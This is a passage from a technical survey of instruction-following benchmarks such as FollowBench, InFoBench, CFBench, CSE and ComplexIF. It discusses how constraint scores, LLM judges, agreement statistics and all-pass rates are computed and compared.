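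These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports average HSRs of 86.0% for GPT-4.1, 83.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 78.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters scored 76.1%, higher than GPT-4 did in 2023.

Comparisons across papers are risky because each team chooses its own judge. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and also tested it. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 70.4% for GPT-4o, which would make it worse than the GPT-4 of 2023.

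Zhang and colleagues report a score of 61.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, while *Instructions are all you need* reports 55.1% and *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, reports 52.0%. This 9.5-point range is wider than the gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The example category may account for some of the difference. *IFDECORATOR* reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.5% on the example prompts. Its average over the other five categories works out at 61.5%, the same as Zhang and colleagues' figure, though that could be a coincidence. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 7.0% on the example prompts, against 58.0% for GPT-4 in 2023. A model of that size can surely copy an answer format, so the low score may have more to do with how strictly the program matches answers.

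The average can also hide losses in individual categories. After training with the method in *IFDECORATOR*, Qwen2.5-7B's overall score rose from 52.0% to 56.1%. Its score on format prompts rose from 60.7% to 73.3%, but its score on content prompts fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. To compare models on FollowBench, a tester should score them all with the same judge and report each category separately.

### Step-by-Step Mastery

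FollowBench measures how well models follow several constraints but doesn't offer a way to improve the models. *Step-by-Step Mastery* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method of adding constraints step by step to build a training dataset, mainly for soft constraints. Running a checker isn't enough to train a model to follow such constraints. Copying answers from a stronger model is also unreliable, because the stronger model may miss some of the constraints.

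The researchers began with 1,500 requests from three public collections. GPT-4o then added up to five constraints on content, situation or style to each request, one at a time. One of the prompts given to GPT-4o came directly from FollowBench, and the others follow the same pattern. Unlike FollowBench, the new dataset records each added constraint separately from the rewritten request. It also includes some verifiable constraints from a fixed list.

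GPT-4o wrote a new answer after each constraint was added. Only the newest answer was written with the latest constraint in view, but it is not always the best, because a model trying to meet a new constraint may violate an old one. In one example, the request is for a short description of quantum physics that includes the terms "wave function" and "superposition state", and the new constraint is to make it easy to understand. The answer written before this constraint was added contains both terms, but the one written after leaves out "wave function".

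To deal with this, the researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge, called the Judger. After each new constraint, it compares the newest answer with the winner of the previous comparison and picks the one that follows the current request better. In the quantum physics example, the older answer wins.

Each comparison produces a preference pair: a request, a better answer and a worse answer. The dataset has 17,043 pairs, ranging from one constraint (3,714 pairs) to five (3,148 pairs). The better answer may still break a constraint. The Judger's instructions put compliance with the request first but also mention helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, so the Judger doesn't check the constraints one by one.

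The researchers then trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. If $I$ is the request, $O_w$ the better answer and $O_l$ the worse one, training tries to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(O_w\mid I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(O_w\mid I)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(O_l\mid I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(O_l\mid I)}\right)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(O_w\mid I).$$

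Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is set to 0.1. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1 and the first part of the formula is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, this part falls to about 0.63.

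DPO alone can reduce this quantity by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse answer's probability falls more. The researchers added the last term to keep training stable. It counteracts this effect by rewarding a higher probability for the better answer.

The researchers also ordered the data from easy to hard, which is called curriculum learning. They trained the model first on requests with one to three constraints, then on requests with four or five. They mixed in ordinary chat examples so that the model wouldn't lose its other skills.

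For LLaMA-3-8B, they compared the full method with versions that leave parts of it out. In the table, "imitation" means supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers. The FollowBench columns show HSR, and the IFEval column averages its four headline figures, all in per cent:

| Training | FollowBench, levels 1–3 | FollowBench, levels 4–5 | FollowBench, all levels | IFEval |
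|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 44.9 | 51.7 | 74.3 |
| Imitation of unranked answers | 59.5 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 73.8 |
| Imitation of the Judger's winners | 57.3 | 44.8 | 52.3 | 75.4 |
| DPO with the Judger's pairs | 58.8 | 44.6 | 53.1 | 78.4 |
| The same, from easy to hard | 59.9 | 46.8 | 54.6 | 78.5 |

The Judger made the biggest difference on the harder levels. Imitating unranked answers lowered the score on those levels by 6.5 points, and ranking the answers first almost eliminated the loss. DPO produced most of the gain on IFEval. The easy-to-hard order added 1.5 points on FollowBench and almost nothing on IFEval.

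The evidence for adding constraints one at a time is weaker. When the researchers replaced the intermediate requests and better answers with those for the full set of constraints, the FollowBench average fell from 54.6% to 53.5%. The step-by-step version was 6.5 points better at level 4 but 3.0 points worse at level 5. With 164 prompts per level, these differences amount to only about five to ten answers, so the experiment doesn't settle which approach is better.

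The Judger's rankings were also only slightly closer to human rankings than those produced by assuming that newer answers are always better. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the human ranking and –1 means the reverse, the assumption scored 0.847 and the Judger scored 0.862. Newer answers are usually better, and the Judger helps by identifying exceptions.

The gains on soft constraints were modest. On the soft-constraint part of FollowBench, LLaMA-3-8B improved from 62.1% to 64.0% on average but fell from 52.0% to 49.9% at level 5. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 76.3% to 78.7% on average and from 63.7% to 69.0% at level 5. FollowBench also favors models trained on this dataset, because similar prompts produced the constraints in both. The gain on IFEval is more independent evidence that the training works, although IFEval has only verifiable constraints.

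In *Instructions are all you need*, an October 2025 follow-up, Ren and colleagues do without the Judger. They assume that an answer written after a constraint is added meets it, and that the answer written just before does not. They train a small classifier on these pairs and use it to supply the rewards for soft constraints, while programs check the verifiable ones.

The assumption concerns only the newest constraint, so it still holds if the later answer no longer meets an older one. It can fail when the earlier answer meets the new constraint by chance, for example if an email was already polite before politeness was required. The easy-to-hard data mattered more in this setup. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.6 points lower on FollowBench and 4.0 points lower on IFEval.

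### Limits of adding constraints one at a time

FollowBench and *Step-by-Step Mastery* both measure difficulty by the number of constraints. This measure is rough. In FollowBench's results, GPT-4 passed 90.0% of the style prompts with five constraints, but only 60.0% of the mixed prompts with one.

*IFDECORATOR* measured difficulty directly by having a model answer each request eight times and counting its successes. Requests with more constraints tended to be harder, but many with few constraints were hard and many with a lot of constraints were fairly easy.

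FollowBench also adds constraints in a fixed order, so the fifth constraint in a request appears only at level 5. A drop there may mean that five constraints are too many or that the fifth one is difficult. A benchmark builder can separate the two by testing each constraint alone and adding the constraints in several orders, while keeping the wording of the main question unchanged. Vasileva regards FollowBench as the closest earlier analysis of how each added constraint affects performance, but notes that it stops at five constraints and doesn't work out the mathematical form of the decline.

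Most FollowBench requests also stack constraints of a single kind. Only 17 of the 164 combine several kinds, as the tenant's email does with its length limit, tone and two dates. A model's score on five style constraints may not predict well how it would handle that combination, especially since the mixed category was among the hardest for most models in 2023.

The constraints in a FollowBench request also form a flat list, and Zhou and Shbita object that a model can deal with them one after another. That isn't entirely true of the Friedman request, where the fourth constraint refers to the case study introduced by the third. Still, the levels don't test conditions such as "if a plumber is coming, ask for the number", and *IFHierBench* points out that FollowBench has no nested constraints that apply to one part of an answer.

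Although FollowBench adds constraints one by one, the model receives them all in a single message. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single exchanges. Xu and colleagues point out that in real conversations, users add constraints at different times, and the earlier ones still apply. For example, a tenant might ask for the email, read it, and then ask for a shorter version, which would still have to be polite and include both dates.

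## Splitting written requests into yes/no questions for a judge

IFEval and FollowBench both start from a base task and attach constraints to it. A benchmark can instead start from a complete request and split it into yes/no questions about the answer. The request can then read like something a person would write, and the questions can cover the base task as well as the constraints, but most of the questions need a judge.

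### From a request to a score

InFoBench splits 500 requests into 2,250 yes/no questions. The 252 easy requests come from an existing collection and average 18 words and 2.7 questions each. Qin and colleagues had experts write the 248 hard requests, which cover subjects from physics to event planning and average 59 words and 6.3 questions each. One expert wrote each hard request and its questions, and another reviewed them until both agreed that the request sounded natural and that each question was clear and covered only one thing.

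The hotel-review request described earlier comes from the hard set. Suppose a model writes ten suitable reviews, but one of them has two sentences and the summary has three:

| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Does the text include hotel reviews? | yes |
| Are there exactly ten, from ten customers? | yes |
| Is each review one sentence long? | no |
| Are five positive and five negative? | yes |
| Does each start with "CUSTOMER" and a number? | yes |
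| Does a summary follow the reviews? | yes |
| Does the summary have two sentences? | no |
| Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points? | yes |

The answer gets six out of eight. The top question checks the base task, so an answer about restaurants would lose points.

InFoBench's score is the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR), which is the number of yes verdicts divided by the number of questions in the whole benchmark. It is the constraint rate, except that some questions are about the base task. Suppose the same model also answers an easy request, for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and gets a yes on all three questions. Its DRFR for the two requests is 9/11, or 82%, while averaging their separate scores of 75% and 100% would give 87.5%. DRFR is lower because a request with more questions counts for more. The hard set has 1,560 of the 2,250 questions,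 so it makes up 69% of the weight in a model's overall score.

InFoBench uses GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 gets the answer and one question, replies YES or NO, and then gets the next question in the same conversation. Qin and colleagues also tried asking all the questions at once and asking each one separately, but asking them in sequence worked better. FollowBench's judge has to identify the constraints itself, but InFoBench's judge doesn't see the request, because the questions are supposed to cover it. It therefore can't check any requirement the experts forgot to include in the questions.

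### Experts, crowd workers and GPT-4

The three experts who tested InFoBench agreed more often about yes/no questions than about 1–5 ratings. The paper's introduction says this was particularly true of the hard set, but in the paper's own results, agreement beyond chance rose more on easy requests (from 0.241 to 0.537) than on hard ones (from 0.302 to 0.493).

Even so, when the experts applied each question to five models' answers, they disagreed on at least two of the five answers for 30% to 40% of the questions. Qin and colleagues attribute this to vague wording, such as requests for a letter of "around" 250 words or an "appealing" title.

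They then compared GPT-4 with crowd workers on the same 50 requests, using the experts' majority verdict as the correct answer:

| Judge | Cost | Time | Questions judged correctly | Model comparisons judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416 | 24 hours | (reference) | (reference) |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% | 59.0% |

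The last column is for comparisons of two models on a single request, where the judge decides which did better or whether they tied. GPT-4 got 59% of these comparisons right and reversed the order of the two models in 3%. Nearly all its mistakes involved ties. With four or five questions per request, one wrong verdict can create or break a tie.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes were basic. It accepted a 17-character string labeled in the answer as having 20 characters, and a three-column grid as a 6×6 grid. It also accepted an "eviction notice" that only restated the request, apparently because the text included the tenant's name.

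Switching to a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge lowered the overall scores of the six tested models by 3.9 to 6.0 points. Qin and colleagues call the new scores "marginally lower", but every drop was larger than the 2.3 points that had separated the second-best model from the fifth. The overall ranking stayed the same. On the easy set, however, GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 in first place, and the GPT-4 version being tested was the same one now used as the judge.

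### What equal weights hide

DRFR gives every question the same weight. The tenant's email loses one point if it gives the wrong dates, which would bring the plumber when nobody is home, and one point if it has 125 words instead of 120, which the landlord wouldn't notice.

*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark of 1,000 prompts, deals with this by marking each requirement as primary or secondary. It draws on 800,000 user queries and 300,000 examples from standard language tasks. Language models added constraints to simple requests and drafted checklists, which people then corrected. A prompt has 4.2 requirements on average, of which 1.8 are primary.

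The benchmark's priority score works as follows. An answer that misses a primary requirement fails. Otherwise, if $A$ is the share of secondary requirements that it meets, it passes when

$$0.5+0.5A>0.8,$$

which means that $A$ has to be above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues based the 0.8 threshold on feedback from users about how satisfied they were with answers. They illustrate the rule with a request to introduce two generations of Meta's Llama models. The content is primary, and the numbering, word limit and sentence limit are secondary:

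| Answer | Primary met | Secondary met | Share of all requirements met | All met? | Priority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 75% | no | pass (0.83) |
| B | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 100% | yes | pass (1.00) |
| C | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 50% | no | fail (0.67) |
| D | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 75% | no | fail |

Answers A and D look the same under the two usual measures, but only A gives the user the right content.

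The priorities can also change which model comes out ahead. GPT-4-Turbo met every requirement on 58.1% of the prompts, compared with 56.1% for Baidu's ERNIE-4-Turbo, but ERNIE had the higher priority score, 69.0% to 67.2%. Under the priority rule, an answer can miss a requirement and still pass only if the prompt has at least three secondary requirements, and the average prompt has 2.4. If there are only two, an answer that misses one gets 0.75 and fails.

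*TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) gives InFoBench's questions different weights without labelling priorities by hand. GPT-4-Turbo arranges the questions about a request in a tree, with the most basic question at the top and questions that modify it below. For example, "Is it a letter?" might be above "Is the letter warm and supportive?". A question at level $v$ gets weight $1/v$.

For the hotel reviews, a plausible tree has "includes hotel reviews" at level 1, five questions at level 2 and the two details of the summary at level 3. The weights add up to $1+5\times\tfrac12+2\times\tfrac13\approx4.17$. An answer without a summary fails three questions with a combined weight of $\tfrac12+\tfrac23\approx1.17$, so it scores 72%, compared with 62.5% under equal weights. The tree therefore also reduces the triple penalty for a single omission.

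To test the weights, Ziems and colleagues had four students rank the questions by importance. The students' rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other and 0.72 with the tree. When GPT-4-Turbo rated importance directly from 1 to 5, the correlation was only 0.28. The weights also changed the order of the models. Llama-3-70B fell from second to fourth of seven, and GPT-3.5 rose from fifth to third. For the pairs of answers where equal weights and tree weights gave the most different results, people's judgments matched the tree weights 68% of the time.

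A tree is still only a substitute for knowing what the user cares about. In the tenant's email, "gives two dates" and "is polite" both depend on there being an email, so they would probably get the same weight. CFBench's labels could distinguish them, but someone has to write those labels for every request.

### How well judges detect failures

All these scores depend on the judge's verdicts. Two benchmarks from 2026 test the judges on answers that people have checked requirement by requirement.

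*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 requests with 653 constraints from InFoBench and ComplexBench, which combines constraints in more complex ways. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers, because stronger models make too few mistakes to test a judge. People labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and seven language models then tried to match the labels.

As 555 of the 653 labels are "yes", a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. That is a useful baseline for the results:

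| Judge | Labels correct | Macro-F1 | Labels that changed across five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

(The figures for Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 are with reasoning switched on.)

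The best judge beat the baseline by less than one point, and several did worse. Macro-F1 is more informative because it averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so the rare ones count as much as "yes". A label's F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of true cases it finds. By this measure every judge beat the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first despite getting fewer labels right than the tiny Qwen model.

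"Partial" was the hardest label. Most judges labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial", so their mistakes tended to favour the tested model. When Lee and colleagues changed only the layout of the judge's prompt, for example by reversing the order of the constraints, between 2.9% and 10.5% of the labels changed, depending on the judge. The changes that affected whether a label was correct fixed errors about as often as they introduced them.

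The other benchmark is larger and has more failures. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, collected 6,011 answers to 842 requests, including requests from longer conversations. About a quarter of the constraints were not met. The researchers tested 22 judges and also had a separate group of people do the same task. In this table, the F1 columns show how well each judge recognised constraints that were met and constraints that were missed. The last column compares the judge's ranking of several answers to the same request with the correct order, on a scale where 1 is the same order and –1 is the reverse:

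| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints missed | Ranking of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The judges have similar accuracy on constraints that were met but vary widely on those that were missed. A builder who looks only at overall accuracy could therefore choose a judge that overlooks most failures.

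The results support splitting requests into questions. Most judges did worse when they had no list of constraints and had to decide which of two answers followed the request better. The ranking score of GLM-4.6, an open model, fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Reward models, which are trained to score answers, did worse still, and none scored above 0.14.

Judges did best on constraints about numbers and format and worst on those about style and the user's situation. They were also worse at ranking answers from stronger models, probably because those answers are better and more alike. If so, scores that rely on a judge will become less reliable as the tested models improve.

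### The same answers under different judges

Having several judges check the same answers can also reveal judge error without human labels. Xu and colleagues did this for the part of ComplexIF that covers soft constraints. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B each judged answers from 14 models. The average all-pass rate was 68.1% with Opus, 64.3% with GPT-OSS and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge on each model averaged 7.1 points.

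The all-pass rate magnifies small differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a task has six independent constraints, and one judge passes 94% of constraints while another passes 92.5%. A response has a 69% chance of passing all six with the more lenient judge and a 63% chance with the stricter one.

Any two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.97. A judge that is slightly stricter with every model lowers all the scores without changing their order, and random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts. It is therefore reasonable to compare two models' scores only when they come from the same judge.

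Xu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-OSS favoured its own answers. It scored them 2.8 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored an unrelated Qwen model's answers 3.9 points higher, so they found no clear sign of favouritism. Favouritism is harder to rule out for Opus, which scored itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points higher than the other two judges did, but scored the two Gemini models, which are of similar strength, about 5 points higher. The difference could come from a preference for related models or from how Opus interprets the questions, which it wrote.

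Even a single judge doesn't always give the same verdict twice. Zhou and Shbita had one judge score the same ComplexBench answers several times with different random seeds, and the score varied by up to 2%. A one-point lead on such a benchmark could be due to chance.

### Why 95% agreement can mean little

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people or with another judge. Xu and colleagues found that two of their judges gave the same verdict on 92.7% to 94.5% of the items that needed a judge. Because many items pass anyway, some of this agreement would occur even if the judges were poor at spotting failures.

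Suppose people check 1,000 constraints and find that 900 were met and 100 were missed. A judge looks at the same answers and catches only half of the failures:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| People: fail | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the people on 950 of the 1,000 constraints, or 95%, but it reports a constraint rate of 95% when the true rate is 90%.

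Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The people pass 90% of constraints and the judge passes 95%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a constraint $0.90\times0.95=85.5\%$ of the time and both would fail it $0.10\times0.05=0.5\%$ of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 86%, and

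$$\kappa=\frac{0.95-0.86}{1-0.86}\approx0.64.$$

A judge that passed everything would agree with the people 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

The kappas for Xu and colleagues' three pairs of judges were 0.53, 0.57 and 0.64, which researchers usually call moderate agreement or slightly better. The pair with the highest kappa had 94.5% agreement, so its figures are almost identical to those in the made-up example. Those two judges disagreed in both directions, so the figures don't mean that one of them missed half the failures. But a single "fail" from one of these judges is weak evidence about that answer.

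Human labels have the same problem. In IF-RewardBench, two annotators initially agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of only 0.67. Wen and colleagues had an inspector settle the differences and then annotators recheck the labels, after which kappa reached 0.87. The whole dataset cost about $15,000.

### Choosing and checking a judge

The simplest way to reduce judge error is to have the judge decide fewer constraints. Zhou and Shbita recommend checking constraints with a program wherever possible and stating which ones the judge decides. In the hotel request, a program can check the "CUSTOMER" prefix and count the reviews, the kinds of detail GPT-4 got wrong. Xu and colleagues could check about a fifth of ComplexIF's soft-constraint items with programs.

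Some countable constraints are hard to check with a program alone. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request for ten titles with at most eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it first has to find the titles, which a model may surround with comments. A language model could extract the titles, and a program could then count the words.

For the remaining questions, it helps to use several judges from different developers and to report each judge's score along with the average. Asking one judge repeatedly helps less. Taking the majority of five judgments per answer raised GLM-4.6's ranking score in IF-RewardBench from 0.42 to 0.48 but did almost nothing for Qwen3-32B. Voting reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

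People should then check a sample of verdicts for each type of constraint, because a judge that is good at checking format may be poor at checking style. The sample needs plenty of unmet constraints. If 90% of constraints are met, 100 random verdicts will include only about ten failures. A judge that catches seven of those ten could have a true detection rate from 35% to 93%. If it catches 70 out of 100 failures, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. A builder can collect failures easily by having a small model write the answers, as Lee and colleagues did.

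Anyone who publishes a score should also give the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. Without them, nobody else can tell whether a five-point improvement came from the model or from a new judge.

### The pressure to drop subjective constraints

A builder who follows this advice will probably find that the judge is reliable on word limits and unreliable on politeness. The easiest way to make the benchmark more reliable is then to delete the questions about politeness. No paper measures how often builders do this, but the incentive is clear, and IFEval openly excludes such constraints.

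Qin and colleagues criticise their easy set for subjective words such as "helpful", and they wrote the hard set partly to avoid them. The share of labels for number constraints rose from 1% in the easy set to 19% in the hard set, while the share for style stayed at about 6%.

Dropping subjective constraints makes a benchmark more repeatable but less relevant, because users do ask for a certain tone, persona or audience. These constraints can still be judged. In IF-RewardBench, people outperformed the language models by the widest margin on style and situation constraints, which suggests that much of the noise comes from the model judges rather than the constraints.

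Wen and colleagues suggest replacing yes/no verdicts on such constraints with finer grades. That may not help much yet, given how badly judges handled the "partial" label in MCJudgeBench. The builder could also make the question more specific, changing "Is the email polite?" to "Does the email ask for the repair without blaming the landlord?" Judges would probably agree more often on the new question. But an email can avoid blame and still be rude, so the builder would have to ask people whether the new question still matches what the tenant meant.

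## Turning separate checks into one score

Checkers and judges produce a list of passes and fails, which the benchmark's builder has to turn into a score. The constraint rate and the all-pass rate summarise the same verdicts, but the gap between them grows as prompts include more constraints.

If failures are independent, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time has a constraint rate of 90% however many constraints a prompt has. By the product rule, its all-pass rate is $0.9^5\approx59\%$ for five constraints and $0.9^{10}\approx35\%$ for ten:

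| Chance of meeting each constraint | All-pass, 1 constraint | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Readers therefore need to know the number of constraints per prompt to interpret an all-pass rate. The table also shows that a small gain in reliability has a large effect on long lists. With ten constraints, going from 90% to 95% per constraint raises the all-pass rate from 35% to 60%.

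These figures assume that failures are unrelated. Without that assumption, a 90% constraint rate with ten constraints is compatible with any all-pass rate from 0% to 90%. The all-pass rate is 0% if every answer misses exactly one constraint, and 90% if one answer in ten misses every constraint and the rest miss none. Readers can't work out one rate from the other without knowing how the failures are distributed, so a benchmark should report both.

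Papers also use the same name for different scores. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* uses "prompt-level" accuracy for the average share of constraints met per prompt, while IFEval uses it for the share of prompts for which every constraint is met.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva measured the decline directly with Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), a benchmark from August 2026. A program draws 1 to 12 constraints from 36 types, rejects combinations that can't be met together, shuffles the constraints and attaches them to a topic. One sample prompt is for an essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs check every constraint, so the scores don't depend on a judge keeping track of a long list.

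Across 15 models, the constraint rate for $k$ constraints closely followed

$$72.0\%\times0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

Each additional constraint lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it was off by only 0.2 points on average for nine to twelve. The all-pass rate fell much faster:

| Constraints in the prompt | Constraint rate | All-pass rate |
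|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.5, the best model, passed at least half of the prompts with up to six constraints. Twelve of the 15 models had dropped below half by the time prompts had three constraints. Vasileva's conclusion that models are reliable up to five or six constraints describes the top two models rather than the typical one.

The curve also depends on the choice of constraints. Models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time, but hit an exact word count at most 15% of the time. Relative to its initial level, the pass rate fell twice as fast for constraints on structure, such as exact counts, as for constraints on particular words or letters. The decline would probably be gentler on a benchmark made of tones, topics and loose word limits.

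Some answers also passed the checks without being useful. When a prompt required blocks of code, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty blocks.

### Answer tags and output limits

Some models' scores in CSE may be too low for reasons that have little to do with the number of constraints. Models had to put their final answer between two tags, and the programs checked only the text between them. If the tags were missing, the programs checked the whole response, including any written reasoning. A model could then fail a ban on digits because its reasoning used digits to count words.

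Most models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 73% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 47%. Vasileva regards a missing tag as a failure to follow instructions, which is fair, but that one failure can turn into a failure on every other constraint in the prompt.

This also distorts the comparison between the two rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 11th by constraint rate (42.1%) but third by all-pass rate (39.4%). Llama 3.1 405B, which always used the tags, had a higher constraint rate (46.4%) but an all-pass rate of only 12.4%. Vasileva attributes the small gap between Gemini's two rates to missing tags, not to an unusual ability to combine constraints. Gemini's responses tended to fail many constraints when the tags were missing and often passed all of them when the tags were present.

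The output limit also affects rankings. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit went up to 16,384. Other models that reason at length might have gained from the same change.

### Planning, corrections and retries

Vasileva tried three ways to delay the decline, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same number of tokens. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, the larger token allowance in that control alone raised the number of constraints at which the all-pass rate fell below 50% from three to five.

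Asking a model to check and revise its answer raised the all-pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Giving a model five attempts and counting the best one raised it by 22 to 24 points at most. If the attempts had succeeded or failed independently, the gain would have been 51 to 54 points. The five answers were almost always worded differently, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

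These experiments are small, and reasoning can still help despite the poor result for planning. Xu and colleagues found that switching on Qwen3.5 27B's reasoning raised its all-pass rate on ComplexIF's verifiable constraints from 22.3% to 37.6%, though it also used roughly eight times as many tokens. With a fixed token limit, a plan may leave less room for drafting and checking.

### Constraints spread over a conversation

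In CSE, the model receives all its constraints in one message. ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, spreads them over a conversation. To build its verifiable part, they:

1. took base tasks from older benchmarks and constraints from IFBench;
2. had a language model plan the user's side of a conversation with four to ten user messages;
3. wove one to three constraints into those messages, with the first always in the opening request;
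4. had a strong model play the assistant, while the simulated user adapted to its replies;
5. filtered out tasks that this model couldn't solve in eight attempts, as described earlier.

The tested model sees this conversation and writes only the last answer, which has to meet all the constraints stated so far. In one example, the user asks for a poem to be revised so that it feels timeless. An earlier message requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed the whole task.

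The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the 1,245 verifiable tasks. That figure is an average over tasks with different numbers of constraints, and nearly half of the tasks have only one. Gemini passed 59.3% of those with one constraint and 31.6% of those with three. Across all 14 models, the averages were:

| Constraints in the task | Constraint rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
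| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

Unlike in CSE, the constraint rate didn't fall. Xu and colleagues infer that adding constraints gives the model more chances to miss something but doesn't make each constraint harder. That is plausible, but their filter could produce the same result. A task with three hard constraints is less likely to survive eight attempts than a task with one, so the three-constraint tasks may contain easier constraints, which would hide any extra difficulty from combining them.

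Between four and ten user messages, the length of the conversation had no detectable effect on the share of models passing a task. The share rose by 0.53 points per extra message, with a standard error of 0.46. Models also met constraints from the opening message about as often as constraints stated just before the final answer. But the first constraint's age always equals the length of the conversation, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. Accuracy does fall in SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations.

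### Why the product rule predicts too little

If failures were independent, the product rule should predict the all-pass rate from the constraint rate. On published averages, it falls far short:

| Data | Constraints | Constraint rate | Predicted all-pass rate | Observed all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, GPT-4 | 5 | 72.3% | 20% | 61.9% |
| CSE, 15 models | 8 | 40.7% | 0.08% | 5.7% |
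| ComplexIF, 14 models | 3 | 37.6% | 5.3% | 12.5% |

These gaps don't prove that failures depend on each other, because averaging over easy and hard prompts can create them on its own. Suppose every prompt has five constraints. A model meets each constraint 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% of the time on the other half, and failures are independent within each half. The overall constraint rate is 70%, so the product rule predicts an all-pass rate of $0.7^5\approx17\%$. The model actually passes 59% of the easy prompts and 3% of the hard ones, or 31% overall.

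Averaging over strong and weak models has the same effect. On CSE prompts with eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of the constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%. Applying the product rule to each of the 15 models separately and then averaging gives a prediction of 1.5% instead of 0.08%. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of the 1.5%. Mixing models therefore explains much of the gap in CSE, but the observed 5.7% is still almost four times the new prediction.

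Single models also meet all the constraints in a prompt more often than their separate pass rates predict. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the constraints in six-constraint prompts, which predicts that it would meet all six in 40% of those prompts, but it did so in at least half. In ComplexIF, where the models are closer in strength, predicting the all-pass rate separately for each model raises the average prediction for three-constraint prompts only from 5.3% to 6.2%, half the rate Xu and colleagues observed.

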